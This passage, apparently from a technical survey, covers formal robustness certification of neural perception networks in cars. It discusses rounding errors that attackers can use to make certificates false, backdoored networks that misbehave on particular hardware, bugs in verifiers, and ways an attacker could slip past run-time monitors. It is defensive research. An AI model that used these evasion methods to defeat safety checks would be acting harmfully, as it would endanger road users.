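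This is a real fault in the proofs, but the lead vehicle could hardly exploit it, because the changes are about 20,000 times smaller than one step of an ordinary 8-bit camera. The incomplete verifier CROWN also did not certify any of the darkened MNIST images, because its bounds were too loose to prove such thin margins.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding makes certificates false for images that a camera could record. The certificates come from a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the image changes. If the margin is 2 and can fall by at most 4 per unit of Euclidean distance, it falls by at most 1.2 within a distance of 0.3, so it cannot reach zero. For three normally trained networks, a search found no false certificates among test images at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3.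 A separate search, which could also use pixel values finer than an 8-bit camera records, found false certificates, but only at distances of about two millionths or less.

The result changed when Murray let the attacker set the network's weights. Adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer, then subtracting its effect in the output layer, makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but leaves large errors in rounded arithmetic. The altered network classified 98.33% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.40% before, but the search refuted 24 of the network's 9,549 certificates. On CIFAR-10, it refuted 370, or 7.9% of the certificates. These counts are lower limits because the search may have missed others.

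Szász and colleagues built networks that recognise the computer they are running on. One had an accuracy of 98.11% when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it handled one at a time, because the processor added the numbers in a different order, which changed the rounding. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed at least two of the five hidden backdoors. Rounding is therefore mainly a danger when the attacker supplies or alters the network, so a manufacturer that buys a perception network from a supplier should take it seriously.

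To account for rounding error, Murray calculates a limit on it and adds that limit to the threshold the margin must exceed. In the example above, the margin would have to exceed 1.2 plus this limit. The stricter requirement eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, and measuring the network's rounding before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates. The method covers fully connected networks and assumes standard rounding rules.

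Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code, with at most 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%. These tools can account for the program's actual floating-point rounding, but they are not yet ready for a perception network.

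### Processing before and after the network

Before an image reaches the network, other software usually crops it, shrinks it and adjusts its contrast. If the proof starts at the network's input, ε limits changes to the processed image, but the attacker acts before the processing.

Suppose a proof covers changes of up to one step in each value of a network's input, and no camera value changes by more than one step. If the software shrinks the image by averaging blocks of pixels, each average also changes by at most one step, so the proof still applies. But a common sharpening filter, which multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four neighbours, can turn one-step changes into a change of nine steps, which the proof does not cover.

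Shrinking the image can also help an attacker. If the software keeps only every tenth pixel in each direction, 1% of the camera's pixels determine the whole input. A picture on the display could look harmless at full size but look like something else after shrinking.

Averaging and sharpening are linear, so engineers can add them to the network as extra layers and verify everything together. The verification also has to include the processing after the network. In the competition's YOLO benchmark, the property concerns the network's raw outputs, so a proof does not cover the later step that discards overlapping boxes. An attack could leave the correct box in the raw output but add an overlapping false box with a higher score, causing this step to discard the correct one.

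### Mistakes in the verifiers

A verifier is a complex program that can be wrong, and a false proof is hard to notice because usually nobody knows whether a counterexample exists that every tool has missed. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, and the organisers only later traced the proofs to a fault involving an external solver.

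In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with known weaknesses. For each chosen image, they picked a random nearby image and trained the network to misclassify it, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else. They let the wrong class win by only a small margin, since a larger one would have helped attacks find the planted counterexample. They then ran strong attacks, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed.

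The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. The networks are small, with inputs of ten numbers or images of 5 by 5 pixels, so that many tools can process them. The benchmark also includes instances without planted counterexamples, to stop developers from assuming every property is false.

Three of the four verifiers reported proofs of false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for 10 of the 20 instances with average pooling, a layer that averages small squares of neighbouring values. The error came from a software library that both tools use, which treated the squares as non-overlapping even though they overlap in these networks. The developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on vision transformers and on a network with a smooth activation function, and the cause is still unknown. PyRAT gave none, but it did not support the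 transformers.

Engineers who checked α,β-CROWN's result with NeuralSAT would have got the same wrong result from both tools. Agreement between tools is better evidence when they share no code. Passing SoundnessBench is also limited evidence, because the benchmark covers only some kinds of layer, and a tool that never proves anything would pass.

SoundnessBench has since become part of the annual verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues state that every instance in the 2025 version has a counterexample, so the competition dropped the precaution of mixing in ordinary instances. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had none. The counts include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so not every incorrect result is a false proof.

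### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which tool is right when one reports a proof and another a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the input limits by no more than a small tolerance, but the tolerance changes the problem the tools have to solve.

In the earlier example with two pixels, the smallest margin is $2.5 - 2r$ when the pixel changes range from $-r$ to $r$. With $r = 1.2499$, the margin is at least 0.0002, so the network is robust. If the organisers let counterexamples exceed this range by 0.0002, a tool could submit one with changes of size 1.2501, where the margin is −0.0002. The proof of robustness and the counterexample would then both count as correct.

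Since 2026, the organisers have checked each submitted input against the original limits, without tolerance. They then run the network on it with one fixed version of the software to see whether the output violates the property. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so rounding can still decide cases very close to the boundary. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check, which would reduce the need to trust a verifier's code.

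### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) studied how researchers justify guarantees for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. A guarantee proved for a model applies to the real machine only if the assumptions connecting the two are true.

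They sorted the assumptions by subject, sometimes under several headings:

| Subject | Share |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model | 53.8% |
| Surroundings, other agents, faults and outside tools | 19.0% |
| Physics, actuators, timing and starting state | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety guarantees were the most common, but they came with assumptions about perception less often than guarantees that a task is feasible or efficient did. Papers rarely stated what they required of a neural network. When they did, they usually described a property from training, such as a bounded Lipschitz constant. Many safety guarantees held only from certain starting states, which matters if an attacker can choose where an encounter begins.

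One paper in the collection bases its safety proof on a usable assumption, that at most $k$ measurements are missing in every window of $m$. Engineers can test this assumption and ask whether an attacker could break it. For example, if a lead vehicle hid from the camera for $k + 1$ successive frames, the guarantee would no longer cover the car.

The study excluded security research, so it cannot show how well papers on attacks state their assumptions. The assumptions were also sorted by hand, and some statements about perception may have been placed under the broad heading "model". Even so, a guarantee against the lead vehicle would depend most on the statements that are missing.

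### Monitoring assumptions while driving

A run-time monitor checks an assumption during operation and switches the system to a safer behaviour if the assumption fails. Its usefulness against an attacker depends on whether the attacker can influence the monitor's measurements.

Suppose a certificate assumes that the lead vehicle's display is at most 70 pixels wide, which is true when the gap is at least 10.3 metres. A monitor could measure the gap with radar and raise an alarm when the gap is shorter than that. The picture on the display does not affect the radar, so the attacker would need a second kind of attack to fool the monitor. If the monitor estimated the gap from the camera image instead, a pattern that shrinks the detected box around the vehicle would make the gap look longer and could also prevent the alarm.

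Many monitors look for unusual inputs, so they need a model of usual ones. Some use an alarm threshold set from recorded data, with a stated error rate. Li and colleagues point out that this rate no longer holds when the data in operation differ from the recordings. An attacker can cause such a difference deliberately.

If the monitor is a neural network, it has an attack set too. If it flags 95% of the pictures known to fool the perception network, an attacker who knows the monitor will search for pictures like the other 5%. HetPoison, the attack on shared messages, became far more effective against a defence that distrusts unusual messages once the attack's training rewarded normal-looking messages.

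Certifying each frame as it arrives avoids some of these problems. Suppose an attacker turns $x$, the image the camera would have recorded, into $x'$ without changing any value by more than ε. If the car can certify $x'$ at ε, the verified set around $x'$ also contains $x$, so the network gives the same answer it would have given without the attack. The car can run this check without determining whether an attack took place.

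Branch and bound is usually too slow for this, but Murray's check takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. So far it works on small, fully connected networks, and it measures changes by Euclidean distance. The check does not detect whether the attacker stayed within the assumed limit, so it could still certify a frame altered by the display. As with smoothing, an attacker could push frames towards the boundary between two classes and leave the car without a certified answer.

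Every monitor needs a response that is safe even if the attacker triggers the alarm deliberately. If the car braked hard at every alarm, an attacking lead vehicle could stop it at will. The response also has to come in time. A monitor that waits for three suspicious frames takes 0.15 seconds at 20 frames a second, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels two metres.

### Six kinds of evidence compared

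The methods differ in which attacker they cover and in how large a system researchers have managed to analyse:

| Evidence | Attacker covered | Time span | Largest system shown | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proof | Any change within a stated set, such as ε per pixel | One frame | VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, though some instances change only one pixel | The set contains every image the attacker can cause |
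| Smoothing | Any change below a Euclidean radius | One frame | Classifiers for full-size ImageNet photographs | The car uses the same noisy vote, and accepts a small chance of a wrong certificate |
| Patch certificate | Any content in a patch of limited size, wherever it is | One frame | ImageNet classifiers | The rest of the image stays the same |
| Closed-loop proof | None so far; any sequence of lighting and weather within stated ranges | Usually a limited number of steps | A braking car with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels | The image model matches the camera |
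| Game solution | An opponent that chooses among listed actions | Up to five steps for two aircraft; unlimited, with discounting, in other games | Two aircraft, each with nine networks that take four numbers | The opponent can influence perception only by moving |
| Simulation | Only the attacks that the search tries | Whole drives | Complete driving software with rendered camera images | The simulator resembles the road, and the search is strong enough |

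Engineers can combine the methods only if their assumptions are compatible. For example, if a patch certificate is used to limit the percepts that the attacker can cause in a game, the game must keep the vehicles far enough apart that the patch never appears larger in the image than the certificate allows.

### What aviation guidance and the ISO standard ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The properties it distinguishes include stability and reachability. Stability concerns whether the output stays the same over a set of inputs, and a certificate at ε = 1/255 is evidence of this kind. Reachability concerns the states a system can get into over several steps, which requires a closed-loop analysis. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, so a developer who follows it still has to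 justify the chosen ε.

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that the trained network is stable and robust across them. Applicants must then verify the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, which addresses the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. They must also assess security threats specific to machine learning. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later guidance. In a 2023 joint report, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal methods as a source of the evidence applicants need.
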